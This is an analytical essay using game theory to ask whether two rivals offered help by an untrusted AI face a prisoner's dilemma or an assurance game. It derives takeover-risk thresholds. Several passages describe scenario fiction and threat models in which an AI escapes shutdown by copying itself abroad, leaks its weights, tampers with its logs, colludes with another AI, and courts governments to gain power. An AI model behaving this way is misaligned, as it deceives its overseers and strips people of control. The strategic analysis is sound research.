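# Does a shared danger from untrusted AI turn rivals' choice to enlist it into an assurance game?

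## The choice facing two rivals, and the games it could be

An untrusted AI is a useful AI system that its user suspects of pursuing its own goals. Suppose two rival factions, which might be states, companies or parties to a war, can both call on such a system. Each faction can enlist the AI, meaning accept its help against the other, or restrain, meaning refuse that help. The choice is unusual because it may end in a takeover, in which the AI escapes human control and both factions lose.

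A faction that beats its rival with an AI's help and then loses control of the AI has won nothing. If it foresees this, it may prefer to refuse the help as long as its rival refuses too. In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, this situation is an assurance game. Writers often liken rivalry over AI to an arms race, and arms races to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties fail to hold back although both would gain by it, but that comparison leaves out the AI takeover. The difference matters a good deal in practice, because in an assurance game mutual restraint holds without an enforcer once each side is confident that the other will hold back.

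### An offer to both sides of a war

In a hypothetical war between two states of similar strength, an AI running on servers that neither state controls contacts each general staff privately and offers to break the enemy's codes and shut down its air defences. Each staff believes this help would decide the war. Each has also seen evidence that the AI deceived the company that built it. Neither knows how the other has answered.

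No such offer is on record, but forecasters have described a similar one in fiction. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario set in 2027, American tests indicate that an AI called Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, meaning its goals conflict with those its makers intended. The President orders it shut down, but by then Agent-4 has copied itself abroad. It leaks its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so that any government with enough computers can run it, and then approaches the leaders of several dozen countries. It concedes that they have reason not to trust it completely, but says they have more reason to fear American dominance. It aims the offer at countries with no comparable AI of their own, since they give up the most by refusing.

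*AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the same group, shows how a rival's progress weighs on the decision. Researchers tell a committee of company and government representatives that Agent-4 may be working against them. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using the system, with a Chinese competitor two months behind. Intelligence officials in the story worry that a rogue AI might ally with a foreign adversary, and a note compares this to the Spanish conquest of Mexico.

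*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) tells that history at more length. After fighting his way out of the Aztec capital in 1520, Hernán Cortés took shelter in Tlaxcala, a city already considering revolt against the Aztecs, and formed an alliance with it. A year later, about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors made the final assault and defeated the Aztecs. The Spaniards later broke their treaties and ruled the whole region, including their allies. Kokotajlo, who is not a historian, offers the case only as suggestive, but it is a fair picture of the choice, because Tlaxcala got real help against a real enemy and still lost its independence.

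### Payoff tables, best replies and equilibria

A payoff table lists what each player gets from every combination of choices. Two factions with two choices each have four combinations, which from one faction's point of view are "both restrain", "enlist alone", "restrain alone" (while the rival enlists) and "both enlist".

Writing down all four outcomes helps avoid overlooking one. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would follow if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, and if both did, and he concluded in favour of building without considering what would follow if neither did.

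The table below shows the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, with faction A's first in each cell and faction B's second. They are taken from Clifton (2020), *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, with 1 added to each so that mutual restraint counts as 0.

| | B restrains | B enlists |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A enlists** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

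A's best reply to a choice by B is the choice that gives A the higher payoff. If B restrains, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by enlisting. If B enlists, A gets −2 by restraining and −1 by enlisting. So enlisting is A's best reply either way, and the same is true for B. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a pair of choices where neither faction can gain by changing its own choice alone. The only equilibrium in this table is for both to enlist, which gives each −1, although each would get 0 if both restrained.

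The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects whom the police can convict only of a minor offence unless one of them talks. Each does better by talking, whatever the other does, so both talk and get longer sentences than if both had stayed silent. Clifton notes that arms races are a standard application, since neither country wants to disarm while the other builds weapons. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, also uses the prisoner's dilemma to represent races for AI capability.

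Each of the two general staffs can reason that if the enemy refuses the AI, accepting it wins the war, and if the enemy accepts, refusing it loses the war. Each side should therefore accept. Given the numbers in the table, this is correct, and no appeal to the common good changes it. The first step is doubtful because it assumes that winning with the AI's help is better than a war in which nobody uses the AI, which would be false if a takeover were likely enough.

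### Five games from four payoffs

Clifton separates two motives for refusing to cooperate, greed and fear. Greed is what a player gains by defecting when the other cooperates, which here is the payoff from enlisting alone minus the payoff from mutual restraint. Fear is what a player saves by defecting when the other defects, which here is the payoff when both enlist minus the payoff from restraining alone. Each equals 1 in the prisoner's dilemma above, but a player in another game can have one motive without the other.

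Remove greed and keep fear, and the result is the assurance game. Clifton's numbers, less 3, give this table:

| | B restrains | B enlists |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| **A enlists** | −1, −3 | −2, −2 |

If its rival restrains, A now does best to restrain too, since enlisting would lower its payoff from 0 to −1. If its rival enlists, A still does best to enlist, for a payoff of −2 instead of −3. There are two equilibria, one in which both restrain and one in which both enlist. Both factions prefer the first, but they can get stuck in the second because a faction that expects the other to enlist does best to enlist too.

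Chicken keeps greed and drops fear. Two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses face. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, sums up the preference: a live hero beats a live chicken, and either beats a collision. Clifton's numbers need no shifting:

| | B restrains | B enlists |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A enlists** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

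Each faction would like to be the only one with the AI's help. But if its rival has already enlisted the AI, enlisting it too would be a disaster (−10, against −1 for restraining), so the best reply is to restrain. In the two pure-strategy equilibria, one side enlists and the other restrains. In a third equilibrium, each side chooses at random, and sometimes both enlist. Chicken also rewards committing first. Clifton gives the example of a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window, leaving the other driver no choice but to swerve. A faction that openly and irreversibly enlisted the AI would be in much the same position.

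In harmony, neither motive is present, and restraint is each faction's best reply whatever its rival does. Deadlock is the other extreme, where both factions prefer mutual enlistment to mutual restraint and so have no bargain to make.

| Game | Payoffs from best to worst | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | enlist alone (1), both restrain (0), both enlist (−1), restrain alone (−2) | both enlist |
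| Assurance game | both restrain (0), enlist alone (−1), both enlist (−2), restrain alone (−3) | both restrain; both enlist |
| Chicken | enlist alone (1), both restrain (0), restrain alone (−1), both enlist (−10) | one enlists and the other restrains |
| Harmony | both restrain (0), enlist alone (−1), restrain alone (−2), both enlist (−3) | both restrain |
| Deadlock | enlist alone (2), both enlist (1), both restrain (0), restrain alone (−1) | both enlist |

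Swapping the two best outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma ranking gives the assurance game, swapping the two worst gives chicken, and doing both gives harmony. Which game the rivals face therefore depends on whether enlisting alone beats mutual restraint and whether joining a rival who has enlisted beats holding out. The danger of takeover affects both comparisons, though not necessarily to the same degree.

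Oye defines states as being in harmony when each would rather cooperate alone than defect alone, as a convinced free trader would keep its markets open even if every other country closed its own. No faction facing a shared takeover could meet that test, because a takeover hits both sides alike, and if none comes, the side that enlisted the AI alone wins. Restraint can still be a faction's best reply whatever the other side does, and the table uses "harmony" in that sense.

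Deadlock, in which rivals have no common interest in cooperating, deserves more attention than it usually gets. Wagner's *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt (another name for the assurance game) are usually inadequate models of conflict between states. Oye takes from this the rule of thumb that an observer of conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why the rivals failed to act on a common interest. If two factions both enlisted an AI, the simple explanation would be that neither thought it very dangerous.

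A description in words seldom shows which game two rivals are playing. Cobben and colleagues had a language model sort 1,612 entries from a catalogue of AI risks. It judged that 604 of them involved real strategic interaction, and matched each of these, on average, to three of six standard games. The matching was deliberately generous, which raises the average. But the description "two rivals, one dangerous AI" still fits at least four rows of the table above, and only the sizes of the payoffs can determine which row applies.

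### What the payoffs are made of

The analysis uses five main quantities. W is a faction's gain from beating its rival, L is its loss from being beaten, and D is each side's loss in a takeover. All three are measured relative to mutual restraint, which is set at 0. In the example of the two general staffs, mutual restraint means that the war goes on without the AI, so W and L measure how much better or worse than that a faction would do. The other two quantities are the probability of a takeover if one faction enlists the AI, p1, and the probability if both do, p2. Where these are equal, p stands for both.

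If only one faction enlists the AI, it gains W unless a takeover follows, which happens with probability p1 and costs it D. The other faction loses L, or D if there is a takeover, because refusing the AI does not protect it from a takeover. If both enlist the AI, a takeover happens with probability p2. Otherwise the war continues with the AI helping both sides, and either may win.

This scheme assumes there is no danger when both factions refuse to enlist the AI, which makes restraint look better than it is if the AI can find a host elsewhere, as Agent-4 does among dozens of governments. It also treats the AI as a hazard with a fixed probability, though an AI that chooses whom to approach and what to tell them is closer to a third player. These simplifications are worth making because they isolate the question of whether a shared danger is enough to change the game between the two factions.

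### Stag hunts, assurance problems and trust dilemmas

The eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau described the assurance game long before it had that name. In his example, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. A hunter who leaves to chase a passing hare gets a small meal, and the others get nothing. Every hunter likes stag best, so none has a reason to leave if he is certain the others will stay, but a hunter who is unsure of them may go after the hare.

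The term "assurance" comes from Sen (1967), *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, which is about how much a society should save. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, explains that Sen's "isolation paradox" is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which defecting is always better, while in the "assurance problem" cooperating is the best reply, but only if everyone else cooperates. The second table shows the two-player version of the assurance problem, where "everyone else" is one rival.

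Jervis applied the stag hunt to states. In his version, a state's first choice is that all cooperate and disarm. Its second is to stay armed while others disarm, its third is an arms race, and its last is to be disarmed while others are armed. He then asks why a player would fear that another might give up its own first choice. He answers that the other may not understand the situation, may act on impulse, or may distrust some third party. Voicing these fears makes things worse, since a player who hears that he is suspected has more reason to expect others to defect and to defect himself.

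Jervis lists further difficulties that states face and hunters do not, and two of them apply directly to an untrusted AI. First, leaders cannot bind their successors, so a rival that refuses the AI this year may accept it next year. Second, many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe, which Jervis calls the security dilemma. If a faction sets aside computers and keeps a line open to the AI, purely as insurance against being the only one to refuse, it will look to outsiders as if it is about to enlist the AI.

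### Building an AI and enlisting one

Most published models in this field are about a race to build advanced AI. Few if any are about whether to enlist a particular AI that is already under suspicion, and results about the race apply only partly to that choice.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task. People who favour racing assume that such a system would overpower any military. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system that powerful would, if it got out of control, threaten the state that built it as much as anyone. They conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game, in which each state would rather that neither built the system and builds it only if it believes that the other will.

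As in the paper, the danger falls on the side that takes the risk as well as on its rival. But some of the support for the paper's conclusion does not apply here. The paper takes no position on how likely loss of control is, and it counts two other dangers against racing, a war between great powers and a concentration of power at home. Factions already at war have suffered much of the harm from the first of these, so their case for restraint has to rest mainly on the danger of takeover, and therefore on p1, p2 and D.

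Enlisting an existing AI is also faster than building one. A superintelligence project needs data centres, chips and electricity on a vast scale before it yields anything, which gives a rival time to react. An existing AI can help as soon as a faction says yes. Enlisting is also easier to hide. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a state could conceal a large building project, because energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would reveal it. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 contacts leaders directly and its weights are on public websites. A government that accepts its help needs computers, which it may well own already, and doesn't have to tell anyone.

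Finally, the two choices differ in the evidence available. Builders worry about a system that doesn't exist yet, and can hope to make it safe. A faction considering an untrusted AI already has reasons to suspect that particular system, which should raise its estimate of p1. Its rival's estimate may not rise as well. In the scenario, the American government publishes its test results, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own logs and human scientists find the results ambiguous. Most of the Chinese experts who read them remain uncertain, but lean towards thinking that Agent-4 is the better aligned of the two AIs tested. They had relied on another AI, secretly allied with Agent-4, to help them interpret the results.

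## When the danger is great enough that neither side wants to enlist first

Suppose faction A is certain that its rival will refuse the untrusted AI. If A refuses too, its payoff is 0. If A enlists the AI, it gains W with probability 1 − p1 and loses D with probability p1, so enlisting alone is worth

(1 − p1)W − p1D.

This is what Clifton calls greed, with the danger of takeover now counted in. The same quantity can be written as W − p1(W + D), which makes it plain that a takeover costs the faction more than D, because it also forfeits the victory it would have had. Greed disappears, and restraint becomes the best reply to restraint, when

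p1 > W / (W + D).

The fraction on the right is the temptation threshold. It depends only on how bad a takeover would be compared with how good a victory would be. The threshold is 50% if the two are equal in size, 10% if a takeover is nine times as bad as victory is good, and 1% if it is ninety-nine times as bad. The table gives the payoff from enlisting alone in units of W.

| Loss in a takeover | Temptation threshold | Payoff if p1 = 0.5% | Payoff if p1 = 5% | Payoff if p1 = 20% |
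|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = W | 50% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| D = 9W | 10% | 0.95 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| D = 99W | 1% | 0.50 | −4.00 | −19.00 |

Nobody can put a reliable figure on W or D for a general staff, but the threshold can be understood without one. One could ask the staff whether it would accept a 10% chance of losing everything to the AI in return for a 90% chance of winning the war, if the alternative were that the war goes on as it is. Its threshold is below 10% if it declines and above 10% if it accepts. If it accepts, one could find the threshold by raising the chance of takeover until the staff changes its mind.

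If the AI has a probability p0 of taking over even when both sides refuse to enlist it, mutual restraint is worth −p0D instead of 0, and the threshold of danger above which neither side wants to enlist first rises to (W + p0D)/(W + D). If D is nine times W and p0 is 5%, the threshold rises from 10% to 14.5%. A faction is deterred only by the danger it would add by enlisting the AI. An AI that has already copied itself abroad, like Agent-4, is therefore more tempting to enlist than an equally treacherous one that is still locked up.

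### Fear of defeat and the decision to go first

The formula leaves out L, the loss from being beaten, because it compares enlisting alone with mutual restraint, and the rival wins in neither case. If W is 10, D is 90 and p1 is 20%, enlisting alone is worth 8 − 18 = −10, whether L is 10 or 1,000.

L matters again as soon as the rival's restraint is in doubt. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. It builds because it prefers a 10% chance of the worst outcome to a 20% chance. If China were certain not to build one, the United States would have reason to build only if the gain from winning exceeded a ninth of the loss from losing control. Fear of defeat can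 make a faction enlist the AI when it distrusts its rival, so it affects how much trust is required, but it gives no reason to go first against a rival that is going to hold back.

The one exception is a side that is losing the war. Payoffs are measured relative to mutual restraint, which for that side means probable defeat. Its W therefore includes escaping that defeat, and it also has less left to lose in a takeover, so its threshold is higher than its opponent's.

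Arguments that an AI treaty could never hold tend to mix the two motives. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms-control arrangement would be extremely unstable, because states would have an incentive to race ahead and would fear that others might do the same. In 2026 the commentator Hunter Ash argued that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is far above 50%, because a rival who secretly built a controllable AI would win outright, and it would be too late to respond.

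*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by the philosopher Vaughn Papenhausen on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes both passages and answers them with the threshold derived above. The danger would have to reach 50% only if a takeover were no worse than victory is good. Ash's worry about a rival's secret success concerns L, and Papenhausen notes that no value of L can turn the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

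The essay is about building superintelligence, but its model extends easily to enlisting untrusted AI. The model assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good, that two racing sides have equal chances, and that the danger is the same whether one side builds or both do. With W and L at 10 and D at 90, a faction's payoffs are as follows.

| Outcome for the faction | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
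| Both restrain | 0 | 0 |
| Enlist alone | 5 | −10 |
| Both enlist | −4.5 | −18 |
| Restrain alone | −14 | −26 |

At 5% this is a prisoner's dilemma, and at 20% it is an assurance game. The factions' characters and their hostility are the same in both columns. Papenhausen claims only that the payoffs allow an agreement, and sets aside the politics of reaching one. The essay calls it conservative to suppose that doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and plausible that it is ninety-nine times as bad, without much argument for either figure. The choice between them matters a good deal, since the first puts the threshold at 10% and the second at 1%.

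### Two other routes to the threshold

The game theorist Vincent Conitzer arrived at the same boundary from a debate about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design successively better ones. At a meeting held by the safety organisation FAR.AI in October 2026, some participants described the choice to start this process as a prisoner's dilemma and others objected. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) sets the benefit of going ahead at 1 and the expected damage to each side at r, so the payoff from going ahead alone is 1 − r. This payoff is 1/4 when r is 3/4, which tempts each side to go ahead, and −1/2 when r is 3/2, which tempts neither. In the notation used here, r is p1(W + D)/W, which exceeds 1 exactly when p1 exceeds the temptation threshold.

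Conitzer imagines a house divided between two tenants who both like candles. The house may be so flammable that a single candle on either side would burn all of it down. If the risk is high enough that a tenant with the house to himself would never light a candle, neither tenant wants to be the first, though one whose neighbour already has candles burning may see no point in abstaining. Conitzer finds it odd that two people would ever end up in that position, and his best explanation is habit. They have always lit small candles without harm, and one day the shop has only very large ones. Rival armies could end up using dangerous AI for the same reason. If each has used weaker AI systems against the other for years, with p1 well below the threshold, each may expect the other to accept the next system too, even though its danger is far above the threshold.

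A model from the American think tank RAND gives a threshold without using an explicit probability of disaster. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that one of two countries will be the first to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into limiting risks. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to be first, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers harm from misuse of AI and war between great powers as well as loss of control.

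Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2 as an example. If both countries keep to the baseline, each expects 6, halfway between 10 and 2. A country that accelerates alone expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 − c, which is 8.4 − c. So it gains by accelerating only if c is below 2.4. In general the dividing line is

c = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when c is smaller than this, and in what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game when it is larger. The coordination game has the same two equilibria as the assurance game. The right-hand side is W, and c corresponds to p1(W + D). If a takeover is nine times as bad as victory is good, c exceeds 2.4 when p1 exceeds 10%.

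In the RAND model, W depends on both the value of winning and how much acceleration improves a country's chance of winning. In the example, first place is worth 8 more than second, but W is only 2.4 because acceleration raises the chance of winning from 50% to 80%. If it raised the chance only to 60%, W would be 0.8. Similarly, a general staff would be much less tempted by an AI that breaks a few codes and slightly improves the odds than by one that decides the war. If the weaker AI is just as likely to turn on its user, refusing it is easy.

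Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that each choose a fixed pace and collect some return in every round until AGI arrives. These returns can make restraint harder to sustain. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and accelerating alone brings in 0.2 more per round than holding back together. On average, nine rounds pass before the one in which AGI arrives, so the extra returns total 1.8, and c must exceed 4.2 instead of 2.4 for restraint to hold. An untrusted AI that helped reliably for years before doing any harm would be tempting in the same way, since each month of help adds to W.

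Despite its title, the RAND report concludes only that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma if both judge the benefits of being first to be greater than the risks. That is an accurate reading of the model, but it means that which game they are playing depends on estimates of danger that the model doesn't supply.

### Can an AI be decisive without being dangerous?

Abraham and colleagues treat the cost c as independent of the size of the prize, and list this as a limitation of the model. *The Manhattan Trap* mainly argues that the two are linked. An AI that could defeat any great power, even one with a nuclear deterrent, could also defeat its owner if it escaped control, so such an AI makes D about as large as a state's loss can be.

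Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive AI also raises the probability of takeover. Such an AI must outclass every other AI system and every coalition that might form against it. Gradual progress would be unlikely to produce one, because other states would see it coming and could catch up or intervene. It would probably take a very fast jump in ability, for instance through AI that automates AI research. Methods that controlled earlier systems might fail on the new one, and engineers would have little time to find others. Anyone who argues for racing because the prize is enormous must therefore accept a large D and a higher p1 along with the large W. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and building alone is worth only 2.

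This argument is a strong reply to people who think superintelligence is decisive but treat its dangers as a side issue. However, it doesn't establish that p1 is above the threshold. If W and D grow in proportion as AI becomes more powerful, the threshold stays the same. The conclusion therefore depends on p1 growing or on D growing faster than W.

The link is also weaker for the two general staffs. Between evenly matched armies, a modest advantage can decide the war. An AI that shuts down air defences for a week might win the war for one side while being far too weak to defeat both armies, and then W would be large while p1 and D were small. But a weak AI may grow stronger, because the side that enlists it has to give it access and resources, much as Tlaxcala gave the Spaniards the strength they later used to rule it. A staff considering a weak but useful AI should assess what it could do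 by the end of the war as well as at the beginning.

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, made an earlier version of the argument in Time in May 2023. Grace wrote that one party can in theory get ahead and win a classic arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, so rushing can be the losing move. The essay compares the AI race to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that Bob may sprint, and that he himself would sprint more carefully. In the essay's account, whether the game is an assurance game depends on how much safety a slower pace adds, whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster, and how much the danger rises as more parties speed up.

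People who hear this argument often answer that the companies and governments plainly are racing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, replies that what people do is a separate question from what would serve their interests. Chess champions can play chess as hard as they like, but if all the prizes are for checkers, they are not at a chess tournament. Grace instead compares the situation to several cities, each hauling a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can do the same, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or enemy agents. This image suits an untrusted AI better than a race does, because a city doesn't need to build the horse, only decide whether to let it in.

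### How much a victory is worth

The threshold falls as W shrinks, so anyone who doubts the value of winning has a reason to favour restraint. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the racing advocates' view as a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and restraint alone 0. They intend only the order of these numbers to matter, and that order depends on the assumption that AGI gives whoever controls it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. They grant this assumption for part of their argument and then dispute it. If a lead in AI falls short of domination, the other states may catch up, and the winner cannot dominate all of them together.

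*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes two reasons for doubt. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other writers expect spies to make any lead short-lived.

If such doubts cut W to a tenth of its value and left D unchanged, a threshold of 10% would fall to about 1%. Whether D stays unchanged depends on the reason for the doubts. Countermeasures that keep a country's missiles safe from an AI under enemy command would also help keep them safe from an AI acting for itself, so they reduce the loss from a takeover as well as the gain from victory. The prospect of espionage is a better reason to expect a low threshold, because a rival that steals the AI, or copies what it has discovered, takes away much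 of the gain from enlisting it first without making it more loyal.

W could also be very large. A reader commenting on Papenhausen's essay pointed out that if winning means controlling all the resources a civilisation could ever reach and using them to promote one's own values, W might equal or exceed D, which would put the threshold at 50% or higher. The reader doubted that real decision-makers think in such terms, and that doubt seems right for a war between two states. A general staff wants to end the war on good terms, and no terms it could get would be worth as much to it as its country's continued existence.

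### Whose losses count

That comparison assumes that the people deciding value a victory and a takeover roughly as their country does, which may not be true. Grace observed in 2023 that whether Meta beats Microsoft hardly matters to most people but may matter a great deal to researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune. The reader who commented on Papenhausen's essay wrote that, for an individual leader, having superintelligence soon could be the difference between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely. Papenhausen answered that government leaders do not take this into account, though the heads of AI companies very well might.

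Differences of this kind can change the game. Suppose a country's people think a takeover would be ninety-nine times as bad as victory would be good, so their threshold is 1%. Their president, who will lose office if the war drags on and be remembered for winning it if it ends in victory, thinks a takeover would be only as bad as victory would be good, so the president's threshold is 50%. If both countries are like this and the danger is 10%, the two peoples are in an assurance game, but the two presidents, who make the decision, are in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman argue that leaders don't need to take the point of view of humanity to cooperate, since a state that cares only about its own survival also loses everything in a takeover. That is a good answer to the worry about national selfishness, but it helps less when a leader's interests differ from the state's.

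A more radical objection is that rivals care about winning above all else. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models two competing economies whose security is their own AI capability minus a multiple of their opponent's. A country that slows down for safety loses ground to an opponent that keeps going, and the result is a prisoner's dilemma. But the quantity each country maximises doesn't include a takeover, so no danger of one, however great, could make either country slow down. In terms of the threshold, this amounts to setting D at 0, as if a country regarded an AI takeover as no worse than continued rivalry. Some rulers may come close to that view, but it is a lot to assume of all of them. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is about W and doesn't indicate what risk of takeover he would accept to win.

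The paper leaves out the takeover on the grounds that domination is an immediate danger and misalignment a later one. This is a better argument than the formula, because an impatient leader can behave much like one who is indifferent to a takeover. Suppose a leader discounts the future by 20% a year and expects any takeover to come ten years after victory. A loss nine times as large as the gain from victory then counts for slightly less than that gain, and the threshold rises from 10% to about 51%. It rises further if the leader expects to enjoy the victory in the meantime. An untrusted AI could therefore make itself much more tempting by convincing its users that any trouble was a long way off, without changing their estimate of p1.

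Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show how much restraint is possible between firms that care only about their own profits. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster may strike at any time and end both firms' profits for good. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. In a middle range, holding the frontier back to let safety catch up is also an equilibrium, and when the danger is high, it is the only one. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier still if the firms counted the harm to society. It also becomes easier the more weight they give to future profits, since those are what they stand to lose.

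## What changes when both sides enlist: assurance game, chicken or harmony

A faction that would never enlist the untrusted AI first may still enlist it second. Suppose one of the two general staffs learns that the enemy has accepted the AI's help. A war in which neither side uses the AI is no longer possible. The staff can refuse the AI's help and be beaten, unless the enemy loses control of the AI first, or it can accept and fight on even terms, adding whatever danger the second enlistment brings.

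Holding out costs L if there is no takeover and D if there is one, so restraining alone is worth

−(1 − p1)L − p1D.

If the staff joins in, assume that each army is equally likely to win. Without a takeover the war is then worth (W − L)/2 to each side on average, so both enlisting is worth

(1 − p2)(W − L)/2 − p2D.

Restraint is the best reply to a rival's enlistment when holding out is worth more than joining in, which is to say when

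(p2 − p1)D > (1 − p1)L + (1 − p2)(W − L)/2.

The left side is the extra loss a staff should expect from a takeover if it joins in. The right side is what it gains by joining, which is an even contest instead of a defeat. When the inequality holds, the staff no longer has the motive Clifton calls fear, just as it loses the motive of greed at the temptation threshold. L matters a great deal here, although it had no bearing on whether to go first. The gap between p2 and p1 matters much more than the size of p2. For example, if the enemy's decision has already created a 60% chance of an AI takeover and joining would add nothing to it, that risk gives a staff no reason to hold out.

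### Sorting the games

Combining this condition with the temptation threshold gives four games.

| | Going first pays: p1 below W/(W + D) | Going first does not pay: p1 above W/(W + D) |
|---|---|---|
| **Joining in pays**: (p2 − p1)D is less than the gain from joining | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
| **Joining in does not pay**: (p2 − p1)D is more than the gain from joining | Chicken | Harmony |

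If each faction gains by enlisting the AI whether or not its rival does, the game can also be deadlock. When W is larger than L, both factions may prefer a war with the AI on both sides to a war without it, because they value a quick decision at even odds more than a long war. With W = 2, L = 1 and D = 9, this happens when p2 is below about 5%. It cannot happen when W and L are equal.

Equal stakes (W = L) also give a simple rule for telling assurance games from chicken. The net gain from joining in then exceeds the net gain from going first by (2p1 − p2)D. If the second enlistment less than doubles the danger, joining in is more attractive than going first, so the game can be an assurance game but not chicken. If it more than doubles the danger, the reverse is true.

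Economists call hostile acts strategic complements when each side is more inclined to commit them if the other does, and strategic substitutes when each is less inclined. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2020) used a bargaining model and found that hostile acts are complements when the losses from conflict are small and the advantage of moving first is large, and substitutes otherwise. The closest counterpart here to those losses is (p2 − p1)D, the added expected loss when both sides enlist instead of one.

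If W = L = 1 and D = 9, the temptation threshold is 10%. Enlisting alone is worth 1 − 10p1, restraining alone is worth −1 − 8p1, and both enlisting is worth −9p2. The table applies these formulas to four ways the danger might combine.

| How the danger combines | p1 | p2 | Enlist alone | Restrain alone | Both enlist | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One enlistment brings all of it | 5% | 5% | 0.50 | −1.40 | −0.45 | Prisoner's dilemma |
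| One enlistment brings all of it | 20% | 20% | −1.00 | −2.60 | −1.80 | Assurance game |
| Two independent dangers | 5% | 9.75% | 0.50 | −1.40 | −0.88 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Two independent dangers | 20% | 36% | −1.00 | −2.60 | −3.24 | Harmony |
| The danger more than doubles | 5% | 30% | 0.50 | −1.40 | −2.70 | Chicken |
| The AIs check each other | 20% | 10% | −1.00 | −2.60 | −0.90 | Assurance game |

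The three rows where p1 is 20% have the same payoffs for enlisting alone and for restraining alone. Two are assurance games and one is harmony, purely because p2 differs.

### When one host is enough

An AI that can use one army's computers to take over doesn't need a second army's, so p2 equals p1. Papenhausen assumes this in a model where the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game at the temptation threshold. Chicken is impossible at any p, because the second side adds no danger by enlisting the AI too.

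Other models of the race to build advanced AI assume something similar. Abraham and colleagues have exactly one country develop AGI, so the dangers from two countries' systems never add up. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a player does not make a catastrophe less likely by waiting. The assumption is reasonable for a system that could overpower the whole world from any starting point, but much less reasonable for an AI that is good at breaking codes and shutting down radar.

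Even here, the incentive to join weakens as the danger grows. With p1 and p2 equal and W = L, a staff gains (1 − p)L by joining, because joining helps only if there is no takeover. That is 0.8L when p is 20% but only 0.1L when p is 90%. At 90%, a second enlistment that added little more than one percentage point of danger would make restraint the best reply. So a very dangerous AI gives an assurance game whose bad equilibrium is only just stable and would disappear if p2 were slightly higher than p1.

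### Two separate AIs

Now suppose each staff has an offer from a different AI, built by a different company, and each AI has a probability p of taking over whatever the other one does. A takeover is avoided only if neither AI manages it, so p2 = 1 − (1 − p)². Substituting this into the condition for holding out and solving for p shows that restraint is the best reply to enlistment when

p > (W + L)/(2D + W − L).

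With W = L = 1 and D = 9, this is one ninth, or 11.1%. The rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma below 10%, in an assurance game between 10% and 11.1%, and in harmony above that. The assurance range is narrow because enlisting the AI first and enlisting it after a rival has done so are nearly the same decision. Enlisting first turns a stalemate into a victory, and enlisting second turns a defeat into an even contest. If those improvements are equally valuable and each adds the same risk, a staff that declines to enlist first will almost always decline to enlist second.

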